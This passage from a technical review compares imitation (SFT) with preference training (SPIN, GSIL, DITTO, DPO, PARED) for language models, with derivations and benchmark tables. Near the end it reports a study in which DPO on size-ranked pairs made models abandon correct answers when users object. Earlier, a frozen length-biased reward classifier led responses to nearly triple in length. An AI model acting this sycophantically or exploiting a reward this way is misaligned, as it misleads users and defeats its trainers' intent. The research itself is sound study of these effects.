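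Once the model also writes B 70% of the time, each order occurs in 21% of pairs. The DPO loss is then lowest at a margin of zero, which means no change to the model because π_t is the reference. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that if the model's distribution equals the demonstrators', no change lowers the loss for any β, and that if the two differ, another round would change the model for some β. SPIN therefore has the same stopping point as SFT.

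### How far one round goes

Training may not reach that point. If each round finds the exact minimum, the optimum formula for pairs drawn from two separate sources gives π_(t+1) ∝ π_t · (q / π_t)^(1/β). The table shows the probability of B.

| β | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.604 | 0.654 | 0.677 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.845 | 0.500 | 0.845 |
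| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.9998 | almost 0 | almost 1 |

Each round multiplies the gap between the model's log-odds and the demonstrators' by 1 − 1/β, so a β of 2 halves the gap and a β of 1 closes it. At 0.5 the gap keeps its size but changes sign, so the model oscillates indefinitely, and below 0.5 the oscillations grow. Chen and colleagues say that their process "naturally converges" because each round raises the probability of responses the model gives too rarely and lowers the probability of those it gives too often. These changes are in the right direction, but they can be large enough to overshoot. They do note that a smaller β makes larger changes, and that increasing β makes training more stable as the model nears its target.

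Real training doesn't reach the exact minimum. Chen and colleagues trained for two epochs per round, so a small β need not produce these swings. But the final model then depends on how long each round lasts.

The SPIN experiments started with Zephyr-7B, a version of Mistral-7B already trained with SFT on the UltraChat200k dataset. Four rounds of SPIN training using 50,000 of the same prompts raised the average score on six benchmarks from 58.14 to 63.16, with gains of 2.66 points in the first round, 1.32 in the second and about 1.04 in the last two together. After two rounds, the model scored higher than one trained with DPO on about 62,000 pairs that GPT-4 had judged.

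The paper describes its demonstrations as human, but OpenAI's models wrote the UltraChat dialogues. The 7-billion-parameter model was therefore learning to imitate a presumably stronger one, which makes it more likely that the demonstrations were better than its own responses.

### Classifying one response at a time

SPIN inherits likelihood displacement from DPO. In *How to Leverage Demonstration Data in Alignment for Large Language Model?*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), some of whom later proposed DIL, found that the implicit reward of the demonstrations fell below zero during SPIN training, which means the model had become less likely to write the responses it was supposed to imitate.

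Their alternative, generalized self-imitation learning (GSIL), begins with a classifier trained to distinguish demonstrations from the model's samples. If the training data contains equal numbers of both, the optimal classifier's log-odds for "demonstration" are log [ q(y | x) / π_t(y | x) ]. This is the logarithm of the density ratio, which measures how many times as often demonstrators write y as the model does. Using this log ratio as the reward in the RLHF objective with β = 1 gives the optimal policy π_t · q / π_t = q.

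These probabilities already add up to one, so the normalising constant Z is 1 and its logarithm is zero. DPO needs a second response to cancel that term, whereas GSIL can score each response by itself. As in DPO, the policy's own log-ratio takes the place of a separate classifier:

L_GSIL = − E_(y∼q) [ log σ(s(y)) ] − E_(y∼π_t) [ log(1 − σ(s(y))) ], where s(y) = β log [ π(y | x) / π_t(y | x) ] + γ

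The constant γ sets how much weight the demonstrations get. The first term is the anchor from the previous section, with γ in place of −δ, so making a demonstration less likely always raises that term. In the experiments, the demonstrations' implicit reward stayed positive.

GSIL can overshoot too. Xiao and colleagues found that a small β usually worked best, but a small β also moves the minimum of the loss away from q. In the example with A and B, one exact round with β = 0.1 and γ = 0 would raise B from 0.50 to 0.997.

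They trained Zephyr-7B on the chosen responses in UltraFeedback. The table gives results for the logistic loss above, one of six they tried. HumanEval is a programming test, and MT-Bench scores conversations from 1 to 10.

| Benchmark | SFT | SPIN | GSIL | GSIL, third round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 40.35 | 53.98 | 55.43 | 57.81 |
| GSM8K | 28.13 | 28.63 | 31.84 | 30.51 |
| HumanEval | 26.82 | 31.70 | 36.58 | 42.15 |
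| MT-Bench | 6.25 | 6.47 | 6.89 | 6.97 |

GSIL's lead over SPIN on HumanEval amounts to eight of 164 problems. On ARC, a science test, SPIN and five of the six versions of GSIL scored below SFT. SPIN also barely improved the GSM8K score here, though GSM8K showed one of its largest gains in the original SPIN experiments, so SPIN's benefits seem to depend on the demonstrations. The demonstrations used here were selected using preference labels, so the training signal did not come purely from demonstrations.

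### Learning from seven texts

One person could not write tens of thousands of demonstrations. *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) adapts a model to a single author with fewer than ten. Its method, DITTO, briefly trains the model on the demonstrations with SFT, then alternates between sampling and DPO. It ranks the demonstrations above the latest model's samples, and those samples above the ones from earlier versions.

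In each training batch, 70% of the pairs compare a demonstration with a sample from the latest model, and 20% compare a demonstration with a sample from an earlier model. In the remaining 10%, a later model's sample is the chosen response and an earlier model's is the rejected one. Ranking them this way means assuming that the model improves every round, which Shaikh and colleagues usually observed but cannot guarantee.

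DITTO keeps the SFT model as its reference throughout, which changes where training can settle. If the example with A and B used only fresh samples as rejected responses, a fixed reference and β = 1, training would stop at 0.604 instead of 0.70. In log-odds, 0.604 is halfway between the starting model and the demonstrators. Stopping short of the demonstrators is useful when the data consists of seven texts, because a model that matched them exactly would only recite them.

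The experiments used Mistral-7B-Instruct and seven texts from each of 20 authors. GPT-4 judged which of two outputs sounded more like a text the author had written. The figures are average win rates against the other methods.

| Method | Emails and blog posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| DITTO | 71.7% | 82.5% |
| SFT | 56.8% | 73.9% |
| SPIN | 51.6% | 62.1% |
| GPT-4 with the seven texts in its prompt | 63.9% | 53.7% |

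The choice of reference mattered most. In a separate comparison on emails and blog posts, DITTO's win rate was 70.1%, and updating the reference every round, as SPIN does, cut it to 45.8%. Drawing all the samples at the start lowered it to 57.3%, leaving out the older samples to 63.6%, and leaving out the pairs of two model samples to 68.1%.

Shaikh and colleagues also asked 16 people to write four demonstration emails each and then choose between model outputs for new tasks. DITTO won 68.8% of its comparisons, SFT 55.5%, and GPT-4 with the demonstrations in its prompt 51.6%. Participants could start from a GPT-4 draft and typically changed nearly half of it, so their demonstrations were often deliberate improvements on a model's writing. Also, when the aim is to write like a particular person, that person's own text is better than a model's almost by definition.

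### The reward inside an SFT model

SPIN, GSIL and DITTO represent the reward only as a ratio between two policies. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead infers an explicit reward before training the policy, so the reward can also score new responses.

*Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) proves that SFT already infers a reward of this kind. Let s_t be the prompt plus the text so far and a_t the next token. The token's logit, Q(s_t, a_t), now represents its long-term value. The value of the text so far is V(s) = log Σ_a exp Q(s, a), the logarithm of the softmax denominator, so log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). The reward for a token is its long-term value minus the value of the text that results, Q(s_t, a_t) − V(s_(t+1)).

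A method called inverse soft-Q learning chooses Q to maximise the total reward of the demonstrations minus the value of the prompt:

J(Q) = E_demonstrations [ Σ_t ( Q(s_t, a_t) − V(s_(t+1)) ) − V(s_0) ]

A finished text has a value of zero, so regrouping the V terms turns the sum into Σ_t ( Q(s_t, a_t) − V(s_t) ). That is the log-likelihood of the demonstration, which SFT maximises. SFT is therefore the special case of inverse soft-Q learning that puts no penalty on the reward.

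The proof is sound, but it is little evidence that this reward is good, because almost any policy is optimal for some reward. The log-probability of a token equals its reward plus V(s_(t+1)) − V(s_t), and this difference is a form of potential shaping, which cannot be inferred from demonstrations. Li and colleagues also prove that the reward is at least roughly as accurate as the policy, but that proof requires a strongly convex penalty on the reward, which the SFT case lacks.

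To improve an SFT model, they compare it with a copy saved halfway through its SFT:

r̂(s, a) = log π_SFT(a | s) − log π_half(a | s)

Using log π_SFT alone as the reward would favour short answers, since each extra token can only lower the total log-probability. Subtracting the halfway model's log-probability largely removes this bias. The model then generates its own responses, and REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning algorithm, credits each token with the rewards from that token onwards.

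In one example, the researchers altered a correct solution to a problem about overtime pay so that it multiplied by 2.2 instead of 1.2. The reward was low at the wrong digit and changed little for most other tokens. This suggests that the reward can locate an error, though this is only one example.

They trained four models on 100,000 demonstrations from Open-Orca, a dataset that includes responses written by language models. The table gives win rates against the SFT model on AlpacaEval, with GPT-4o as the judge.

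| Model | SPIN | GSIL | Token rewards | Token rewards without the halfway model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.2% | 58.1% | 60.6% | 49.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 55.5% | 56.2% | 57.3% | 46.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 58.3% | 59.2% | 61.0% | 44.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 58.6% | 60.3% | 66.7% | 50.6% |

The gains disappear without the halfway model. The reward therefore measures the change during the second half of SFT, and reinforcement learning pushes the model further in the same direction. Suppose B had a probability of 0.60 halfway through SFT and 0.65 at the end. With a KL penalty of strength 1 towards the SFT model, the best policy for this reward gives B a probability of 0.697. If demonstrators write B 70% of the time, more SFT would also move B's probability towards 0.70. A longer SFT run is therefore the obvious control, but the main comparison doesn't include one.

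### A reward made of eight features

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, July 2026) limits the reward to properties that a person can inspect. Its method, PARED, describes each response by eight numbers: helpfulness and harmlessness scores from a larger language model, the shares of five automatically identified topics, and length. A logistic classifier uses these numbers, their squares and their products to separate demonstrations from samples of the model being trained. The reward is the logarithm of the classifier's probability that a response is a demonstration. Reinforcement learning maximises this reward with a KL penalty, while the researchers keep refitting the classifier to the model's latest responses.

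Despite the title, GPT-5.1 wrote the 4,000 demonstrations in the main experiment, half for adult users and half for children. The experiment trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared each trained model with the original, and the win rates exclude ties.

| Training | Starting from the original model | Starting from the SFT model |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 79.0% | – |
| DPO, demonstration over sample | 46.9% | 82.0% |
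| Reinforcement learning on the two scores alone | 72.4% | 73.8% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 85.8% |

PARED worked best after SFT and did not replace it. The DPO result from the original model may mean that demonstrations were not reliably better than samples, as the method assumes, or only that DPO changed the model too little. Consistent with the second explanation, the judge gave no consistent verdict on 344 of DPO's 800 comparisons, compared with 139 for SFT, and DPO's learning rate was about 600 times smaller. The pairs were fixed in advance, so the experiment did not test SPIN's repeated sampling.

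The two scores add outside judgments of quality, so it is hard to tell how much the demonstrations contributed. For Qwen after SFT, training on the scores alone lowered the win rate from 79.0% to 73.8%, so learning from the demonstrations how to weigh the features clearly helped. With Gemma-3-4B, training on the scores alone did better. The win rate was 50.1% after SFT, 61.8% after adding PARED and 75.9% after instead adding reinforcement learning on the scores alone.

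### When the model is better than the demonstration

Suppose B is the better of two answers, A and B, and the model already writes B 90% of the time, while demonstrators write it 70% of the time. SPIN labels A as better in 0.30 × 0.90 = 27% of its pairs, and B as better in only 0.70 × 0.10 = 7%. Among pairs that contain both answers, 79% have the wrong label. One exact round with β = 1 would lower the model's probability of writing B to 70%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set of demonstrations limits performance.

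Models can nevertheless end up better than their demonstrations. After Xiao and colleagues trained a model with GSIL on the chosen responses in Anthropic's HH data, GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to those responses about 60% of the time. If those judgments were correct, another round of training would mislabel most pairs, because it would again treat the demonstration as the better response. The model may have surpassed the demonstrations by overshooting. With a small β, training exaggerates whatever distinguishes the demonstrators from the model, which helps when they differ mostly in quality.

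PARED's results after SFT fit this explanation. As the Qwen model's win rate rose, the measured distance between its features and those of the demonstrations increased from 0.0075 to 0.0236, so the improvement did not come from closer imitation.

The same exaggeration does harm when the difference between demonstrations and model responses is superficial. Wiliński and colleagues repeated the training with a classifier that they fitted once and then froze. It had learned to associate length with demonstrations. The average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, the classifier ranked a demonstration above a model response only 7.6% of the time, but the model's win rate was 58.1%, below the SFT model's 79.0%. Refitting the classifier kept responses near 648 tokens, and the win rate reached 85.8%. A model that outscores its demonstrators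 under a learned reward may therefore have become worse.

Recognising a demonstration is also different from recognising a good answer. In another test, PARED's classifier ranked demonstrations above samples from GPT-OSS-20B 83% of the time for adults and 91% for children. But when it picked the best of 16 samples, the judge preferred its pick to a random alternative in only 58.2% of decided comparisons. The samples were fairly similar, which probably explains part of the gap.

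Shaikh and colleagues offer a theorem about when DITTO beats its demonstrators. If π* is the best policy under the RLHF objective J, with reward r and penalty strength β, and π̂ is the policy DITTO produces, then the model earns a higher average reward than the demonstrations if

J(π*) − E_demonstrations[r] > β · KL(π̂ ‖ π*) − β · KL(π̂ ‖ π_ref)

The derivation of DPO showed that J(π̂) equals J(π*) − β · KL(π̂ ‖ π*). Substituting this and writing out J(π̂) reduces the condition to the model's average reward being higher than the demonstrations'. The theorem is therefore true but assumes what it is meant to prove. It is also hard to reconcile with the paper's definition of an expert as the policy with the highest possible average reward, which no model could beat.

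### Could more SFT do the same?

At the start of each round, every pair has the same weight, β/2, so by Swamy and colleagues' result on imitation, SPIN's average gradient is the SFT gradient multiplied by β/2. GSIL with γ = 0 starts the same way. Both methods diverge from SFT only later in the round, once the weights change and the samples no longer come from the current model. Any advantage over SFT must come from that later part of the round or from a poorly trained SFT baseline.

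Extra epochs of SFT don't seem to explain SPIN's gains. Chen and colleagues continued SFT for a second and third epoch on the full UltraChat200k dataset and gained less than one point, compared with about five from four rounds of SPIN. This comparison doesn't rule out a better choice of learning rate or regularisation as the explanation.

Shaikh and colleagues also trained their SFT baseline for longer, and DITTO still led it by 11.7 percentage points on average. But the baseline's win rates varied widely across the ten email and blog authors, from 18% to 86%, while DITTO's ranged from 58% to 82%. Tuning SFT separately for each author might have closed some of the gap.

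In an experiment with UltraFeedback prompts and demonstrations from DeepSeek-V3.2, Wiliński and colleagues tuned SFT more carefully by trying several learning rates and keeping the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. That checkpoint won 56.1% of decided comparisons with the original Qwen model. PARED won 66.6% when it started from that checkpoint and 71.7% when it started from the original model. Better-tuned SFT therefore still did worse than PARED here, but PARED again had the evaluator's scores to learn from, and a judge might prefer a different SFT checkpoint from the one with the lowest loss.

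Using more demonstrations helped more than applying PARED to the same ones. With 500 demonstrations in the main experiment, SFT won 57.9% of decided comparisons, and adding PARED raised this to 65.5%. With 4,000 demonstrations, SFT alone won 79.0%.

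## What experiments find when the same data is used both ways

Any set of preference pairs can be used to compare the two signals, by training one copy of a model to imitate the chosen responses and another to prefer those same responses to the rejected ones. The RLHF models in the 2022 InstructGPT comparison had also been through SFT, so it was not a test of this kind. Later experiments come closer. The two methods differ most when the chosen responses are worse than what the model can already write.

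### Weak responses that help only in pairs

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) started from UltraFeedback and removed every response by a model that people rated about as highly as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, or higher. In the remaining pairs, a weak model had written the chosen response, and the rejected one was even worse. They trained each of two Llama models with SFT on the chosen responses and, separately, with DPO on the pairs. The table gives averages over eight benchmarks.

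| Model | Before | SFT on chosen responses | DPO on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

Imitation lowered the larger model's score by 7.8 points, and its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 24.9% to 8.9%. DPO on the same text raised the score by 0.6 points. Most of the gap between the two methods therefore comes from the drop under imitation.

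Geng and colleagues' explanation, the delta learning hypothesis, is that a pair of responses can improve a model beyond the quality of either one, because the model learns from the difference between them. To test this more strictly, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct only on responses no better than its own. It and the weaker 3B model answered the same 50,000 prompts. SFT on its own answers lowered the 8B model's average from 63.9 to 62.7. DPO that preferred its own answers to the weaker model's raised the average to 64.3, and DPO with the labels reversed lowered it to 63.2. The 0.4-point gain is small enough that it might disappear in another run. The 1.1-point gap between the two label orders is better evidence, since both runs used the same text.

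### Three headings against two

Another of their experiments replaced quality with something easy to count, the number of bold section headings in a response. Before training, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 headings per response.

| Training | Headings per response |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on responses with 9 | 24.6 |
| SFT on responses with 3 | 4.4 |
| SFT on responses with 2 | 2.9 |
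| DPO, 3 preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 preferred to another 3 | 6.1 |

When trained on pairs that preferred three headings to two, the model went from six headings to 81, turning nearly every word into a heading. Geng and colleagues count this as strong support for their hypothesis, and it does show that the model learned a direction from the pairs instead of copying the chosen responses. But a user who liked the original six headings would find 81 useless, and the training included no signal to stop adding them. The chosen response has more headings in every pair, so DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows, and no pair contains a response with too many headings.

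SFT didn't match its data exactly either. After training on responses with nine headings, the model wrote an average of 24.6, perhaps because a few outputs had very many. Still, SFT on responses with three headings moved the model towards three, while DPO with three headings as the better option moved it away.

Extrapolation is safer for a quality like correctness, because an answer can't be too correct.

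### How two weak sources can improve a stronger student

A question with one right and one wrong answer can illustrate why pairs of weak responses can help. Suppose the student, the model being trained, answers correctly 80% of the time, the source of the chosen responses 60%, and the source of the rejected responses 40%. If the student imitates the chosen source, its accuracy drops to 60%.

For DPO, what matters is how often each combination occurs.

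| Chosen response | Rejected response | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| right | wrong | 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% |
| wrong | right | 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% |
| same answer | same answer | 48% |

Pairs that contain the same answer twice have no effect. In the other pairs, the right answer is chosen 36 times for every 16 times it is rejected, a ratio of 2.25. By the optimum formula for pairs from two separate sources, DPO with β = 1 multiplies the student's odds of giving the right answer by this ratio. The odds therefore rise from 4 to 1 (80%) to 9 to 1 (90%). With β = 2 the student would reach 86%, and with β = 0.1 over 99.9%.

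DPO gets this result even though the chosen answer is the wrong one in 16% of the pairs. It keeps the student's existing knowledge, in the form of the reference policy, and adds only what distinguishes the two sources, whereas imitation replaces the student's knowledge with the chosen source's.

One reason the calculation can fail is that it applies to a single prompt, while benchmark scores are averages over many. Suppose the student always answers four out of five questions correctly and never the fifth. Its odds on the fifth are zero and stay zero when multiplied by 2.25, so it can improve on that question only by generalising from others.

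The kind of mistake matters too. Suppose that there are two wrong answers, X and Y.

| | Right | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| Chosen source | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Rejected source | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| Student after DPO with β = 1 | 72% | 27% | 1% |

The chosen source gives the right answer one and a half times as often as the rejected source, but it makes mistake X three times as often, so DPO favours X most. The student becomes worse because X was already its more common mistake.

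Geng and colleagues prove a version of this condition for logistic regression, a simple classifier that weighs up the features of an input. Let α be the alignment (the cosine of the angle) between a classifier's weights and the ideal ones, with α₀ for the student, α_c for the chosen source and α_r for the rejected one. In enough dimensions, and with a suitable number of training steps, the student very probably improves if

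(α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) − α₀ · N > 0

The first term is the useful signal, which shrinks as the student gets better. N measures how much the difference between the sources points in the direction of the student's existing errors. Accuracies of 80%, 60% and 40% correspond to alignments of 0.81, 0.31 and −0.31. The useful signal is then 0.62 × 0.35, or 0.21, and the student improves as long as N is below about 0.26.

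The proof assumes that N is usually close to zero, which is true when errors point in random directions in a high-dimensional space. This assumption is less safe for language models, which learn from overlapping text and probably share many of their errors. The theorem also uses a simpler loss than DPO and fixes the length of training, because a student trained for too long starts to learn the sources' mistakes.

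### Replacing the strong teacher

Tülu 3 is an openly documented recipe for turning Llama 3 into a chatbot. For its preference data, models with up to 72 billion parameters responded to 271,000 prompts, and GPT-4o scored the responses at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the 8-billion-parameter SFT model, but had one small model write every chosen response and a smaller model from the same family write every rejected one. They did not have the pairs judged. The averages below are over 11 benchmarks.

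| Preference data | Average after DPO | Chosen source's GSM8K score | Student's GSM8K score after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 57.2 | – | 76.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 | 66.2 | 79.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 | 75.7 | 81.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 | 77.7 | 83.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | 63.0 | – | 84.2 |

Training on the best pair of small models matched training on the original data. However, Qwen 2.5 3B, which wrote the chosen responses in that pair, was much better than the student at math. It scored 63.1 on the MATH benchmark, where the student scored 31.2, and its overall average of 57.5 was slightly above the student's. Some of the student's rise to 42.6 on MATH may therefore be ordinary learning from a better teacher. The 1.5B model, whose average was 11.4 points below the student's, is a clearer test of whether a student can learn from a weaker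 model. The student still gained 2.1 points in that case.

Labelling pairs by model size worked about as well as using a judge. When GPT-4o relabelled the pairs from the 3B and 1.5B models, it agreed with the size rule 80.5% of the time, and training on its labels gave an average of 62.9, compared with 63.4 for the size rule. The recipe also raised OLMo-2-7B from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 for that model's original preference data.

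Geng and colleagues then tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models. The gains grew with the gap between the models' quality ratings, which GPT-4o gave on a five-point scale, up to a gap of about 0.55, and then levelled off. SFT on the same models' responses helped only if the source was stronger than the student. DPO with the 3B model as the chosen source beat SFT on responses from the 72B model. That comparison somewhat favors DPO, because it uses the best rejected source for each chosen source and because the student had already learned from strong demonstrations during its earlier SFT.

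Two pairings made the student worse, those that preferred the 72B model's responses to the 32B's and to the 14B's. The two-answer calculation does not predict this. If the student is right 50% of the time and the sources 90% and 80%, DPO with β = 1 should still raise the student to 69%, and imitating the better source should raise it to 90%. The harm must come from something the calculation leaves out. Geng and colleagues suspect likelihood displacement, since the log-likelihood of both responses fell in these runs, and both responses were much better than the student's own.

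### What else separates the two sources

A large model's responses differ from a small one's in more than correctness. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) used a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model to write pairs of maths solutions in all four combinations of right and wrong, then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on each set. The best and worst combinations differed by only 1.1 points, and even pairs of two wrong solutions improved the model. So a model can learn something about reasoning from a pair in which both answers are wrong, but the same result means that the label "chosen" reflects much besides correctness.

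Some of what it carries is style. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, consider any feature f that a response either has or lacks, such as bullet points. If the chosen source uses it in a share p_c of its responses and the rejected source in a share p_r, then someone who looks only at this feature can guess the label with accuracy

½ + ½ |p_c − p_r|

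Suppose one model writes all the chosen responses and another writes all the rejected ones, and bullet points appear in 90% of the chosen responses and 30% of the rejected ones. Picking the response with bullet points, and guessing when both or neither have them, then identifies the chosen response 80% of the time. More data from the same two models doesn't help, because the gap stays the same. If many models contribute and each model's responses can be either chosen or rejected, much of the gap averages out, unless better models also tend to use bullet points.

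Curci and colleagues regenerated the preference data for OLMo2-1B, which originally came from many models and a judge, using single pairs of models instead. Training on the original data raised the model's average on four benchmarks by 4.80 points, while training on the single-pair data lowered it by 0.14 points on average. Six other models, from 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, also gained less from single-pair data than from the original data, and half of them got worse. Using more models to generate the data made up part of the shortfall for most models, even without a judge.

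This may not contradict Geng and colleagues' result with OLMo-2-7B, because the sources differed in size relative to the student. The chosen sources in the Tülu recipe were smaller than the student, while those in the OLMo2-1B test were all larger, with up to 32 billion parameters. Some of the rejected sources in that test were also larger than the student, so these pairs may resemble the two Qwen pairings that did harm. The later study is therefore good evidence that the size rule doesn't work for every student and every pair of sources, but weaker evidence about learning from responses below the student's level.

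Open recipes have adopted the rule with some caution. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes preference pairs in which Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen response and Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected one, following Geng and colleagues, alongside pairs judged by a GPT model. Its developers widened the difference in quality within the judged pairs by always including responses from weaker models and rejecting the worst response. They also had to control for length, since larger models write longer answers. The recipe uses the difference between two sources but doesn't depend on weak data, because the chosen responses for a 7B student come from a 32B model.

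In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that DPO on this data had the unwanted side effect of making a model more likely to abandon correct answers when a user objects. They took 1,000 factual questions that a model had answered correctly, had the user object, and counted how often the model switched to a wrong answer. OLMo-3-7B switched 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO. The rate was 35% after training on the Qwen pairs alone, and 0.6% when the chosen and rejected labels were swapped. Qwen3 32B gives in to such objections 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B.

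SFT on the same chosen responses raised the rate by less than half as much as DPO did. Six other preference losses raised it at least as much as DPO, including IPO, which has a finite target for the margin, and ORPO, which includes a full imitation term. Neither a finite target nor an imitation term helps if the difference between the sources is itself undesirable.

The problem would be hard to find by reading the data. Only 4% of the examples have more than one turn, and a search found just 11 in which the user corrects a fact, none of them showing the model give in wrongly. Blank and colleagues trained 15 students on different pairs of models and found that the logarithm of the ratio between the two sources' sycophancy rates predicted the student's rate well (R² = 0.76). They derive this measure from DPO's implicit reward, but the derivation is loose because the training prompts hardly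 ever contain an objection. Larger models were also often more sycophantic, so the ratio partly measures the difference in size. The result from reversing the labels is the most convincing, since that experiment changed only which response was chosen.

### Where the rejected responses should come from

A developer with good demonstrations still has to choose which rejected responses to pair them with. SPIN uses the student's own responses. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, tested whether responses from a smaller model work better. They first trained Qwen2.5 students with 7 to 72 billion parameters to imitate GPT-4o's solutions to 75,752 programming problems, then trained them with DPO on 24,248 other problems. The chosen solutions had all passed their tests and the rejected ones had all failed, so each pair was ranked correctly. Only the source of the rejected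 solutions varied.

In all 18 combinations that took rejected solutions from a smaller model, the student did better than when the rejected solutions were its own failures. The 14B student's success rate rose from 59.7% to 63.3% as the share of rejected solutions from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 0% to 100%. The small model also took less compute to run.

A student that has just imitated a good teacher tends to produce wrong solutions that are close to the right one, so the pair offers little contrast. This agrees with Razin and colleagues' finding that similar pairs cause displacement. It fits less well with Ren and Sutherland's account, in which pushing down unlikely responses does the most harm. When Cai and colleagues picked rejected solutions to which the student assigned lower probability, the results improved for every source, in one case from 61.9% to 63.1%.

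Other tests suggest that much of what the student learned was not specific to the problem. Rejected solutions that the researchers had moved to unrelated prompts still worked better than gibberish of the same length, even when their code tokens were in random order. Gibberish added little beyond what the student gained from further training on the chosen solutions alone. It seems that a rejected response must belong to the right kind of task but doesn't always have to answer the same question.

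### Splitting a budget between the two

Most of these experiments start from a model that has already been through SFT, but Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, started from base models. They asked how to divide a fixed number of examples between demonstrations and preference pairs. They did over 1,000 training runs, with budgets from 100 to 20,000 examples, on summarisation, helpfulness, instruction following and grade-school maths.

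With fewer than 1,000 examples, using all of them for SFT worked best. With more examples, the best share of preference data grew, often to three quarters. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples with a quarter used for SFT did about as well as 20,000 with three quarters used for SFT. In maths, even the best split was only modestly better than SFT alone.

DPO without SFT worked badly. Smaller base models improved little or not at all, and even the 8B model improved only modestly in maths with 10,000 pairs. The base model often answered with a single word or phrase, whereas the chosen solutions reasoned step by step in a fixed format. DPO encouraged some reasoning but didn't teach the format. Using up to 10% of the budget for SFT first solved this and raised scores on tests such as GSM8K by 15 to 20%. A smaller β, which lets the model move further from its starting point, helped slightly.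 A few demonstrations are apparently enough to make the right kind of response likely, and comparisons can then refine it.

The count treats a demonstration and a preference pair as equally expensive. Raghavendra and colleagues paid $0.0023 per demonstration and $0.0011 per preference label from GPT-4o, and they cite human prices of $0.50 to $1.00 per demonstration and $0.67 per label. Preference data remained the better use of a large budget under most of the price ratios they tried, but not when a demonstration was much cheaper than a preference label. For some tasks, the demonstrations and pairs also came from different datasets, which may explain part of the result.

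On a narrower task, the two methods can perform almost equally well. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 to tell whether two questions mean the same thing. For DPO, the correct label was the chosen response and the incorrect label the rejected one. SFT alone reached 89.87% accuracy, DPO alone 89.46%, and SFT followed by DPO 90.05%. Each figure comes from the best checkpoint of a single run, selected on the same 40,430 examples used for the comparison, and has a standard error of about 0.15 points.

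There is a mathematical reason for the similarity. The DPO loss that Feng and Yang give has no reference policy:

L = −log σ( β [ log P(y_w | x) − log P(y_l | x) ] )

With only two labels, P(y_l | x) is 1 − P(y_w | x). If β is 1, the logistic function returns P(y_w | x), and the loss becomes −log P(y_w | x), the SFT loss. The experiment's β of 0.2 makes the best-fitting probabilities more extreme but doesn't change which label is more probable. When the pair contains every possible answer, choosing one is the same as demonstrating it, so this experiment provides little evidence about open-ended writing, where a pair leaves out almost all possible answers.

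### Robots and simulated worlds

Robots allow a similar comparison, with sequences of movements in place of text. In *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies*, Luu, Ton and colleagues (2026) began with policies that succeeded about 40% of the time. Each policy attempted its task 500 times, and an algorithm scored segments of these attempts by how much progress they made compared with human demonstrations. The researchers paired the segments, treated the higher-scoring one in each pair as the chosen one, and trained the policy with a loss much like DPO's.

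Imitating all the attempts together with the demonstrations barely helped and sometimes hurt, as expected when more than half of the attempts fail. Preference training could use the failures. In a test on ten household tasks, a larger robot model succeeded 50.5% of the time before further training, 64.8% after imitating the demonstrations and its own successes, and 72.1% after preference training, even though preference training was not given information about which attempts had succeeded and imitation was.

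Demonstrations were still essential. The table gives the robot's success rates when the training pairs came from its own attempts and different numbers of demonstrations.

| Training data | Lift a cube | Move a can | Fit a square nut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 44.0% | 42.7% | 39.3% |
| Robot's attempts only | 32.7% | 64.7% | 51.3% |
| Attempts and 40 demonstrations | 95.3% | 88.0% | 56.7% |
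| Attempts and 120 demonstrations | 96.7% | 89.3% | 72.0% |

Without demonstrations in the pairs, the policy's success rate at lifting a cube fell from 44.0% to 32.7%. This fall is uncertain because the rates vary by several points between runs, but the rise to 95.3% with 40 demonstrations is far too large to be chance. A chosen segment from the robot's own attempts only has to be better than one from another attempt, while a human segment can contain a movement that the robot rarely makes. Even the run without demonstrations in the pairs relied on them indirectly, because the algorithm still used them to score progress.

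Comparisons are least efficient when the learner needs to know exactly what happens. In *RENEW*, Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) trained world models, which predict the next state of an environment from the current state and an action. One set learned from 1,000 observed transitions. Another learned only from judgments of which of two imagined sequences was more realistic, with the log-likelihood of each sequence used in place of a reward. The judgments came from a program that knew the true dynamics, so they contained no human error.

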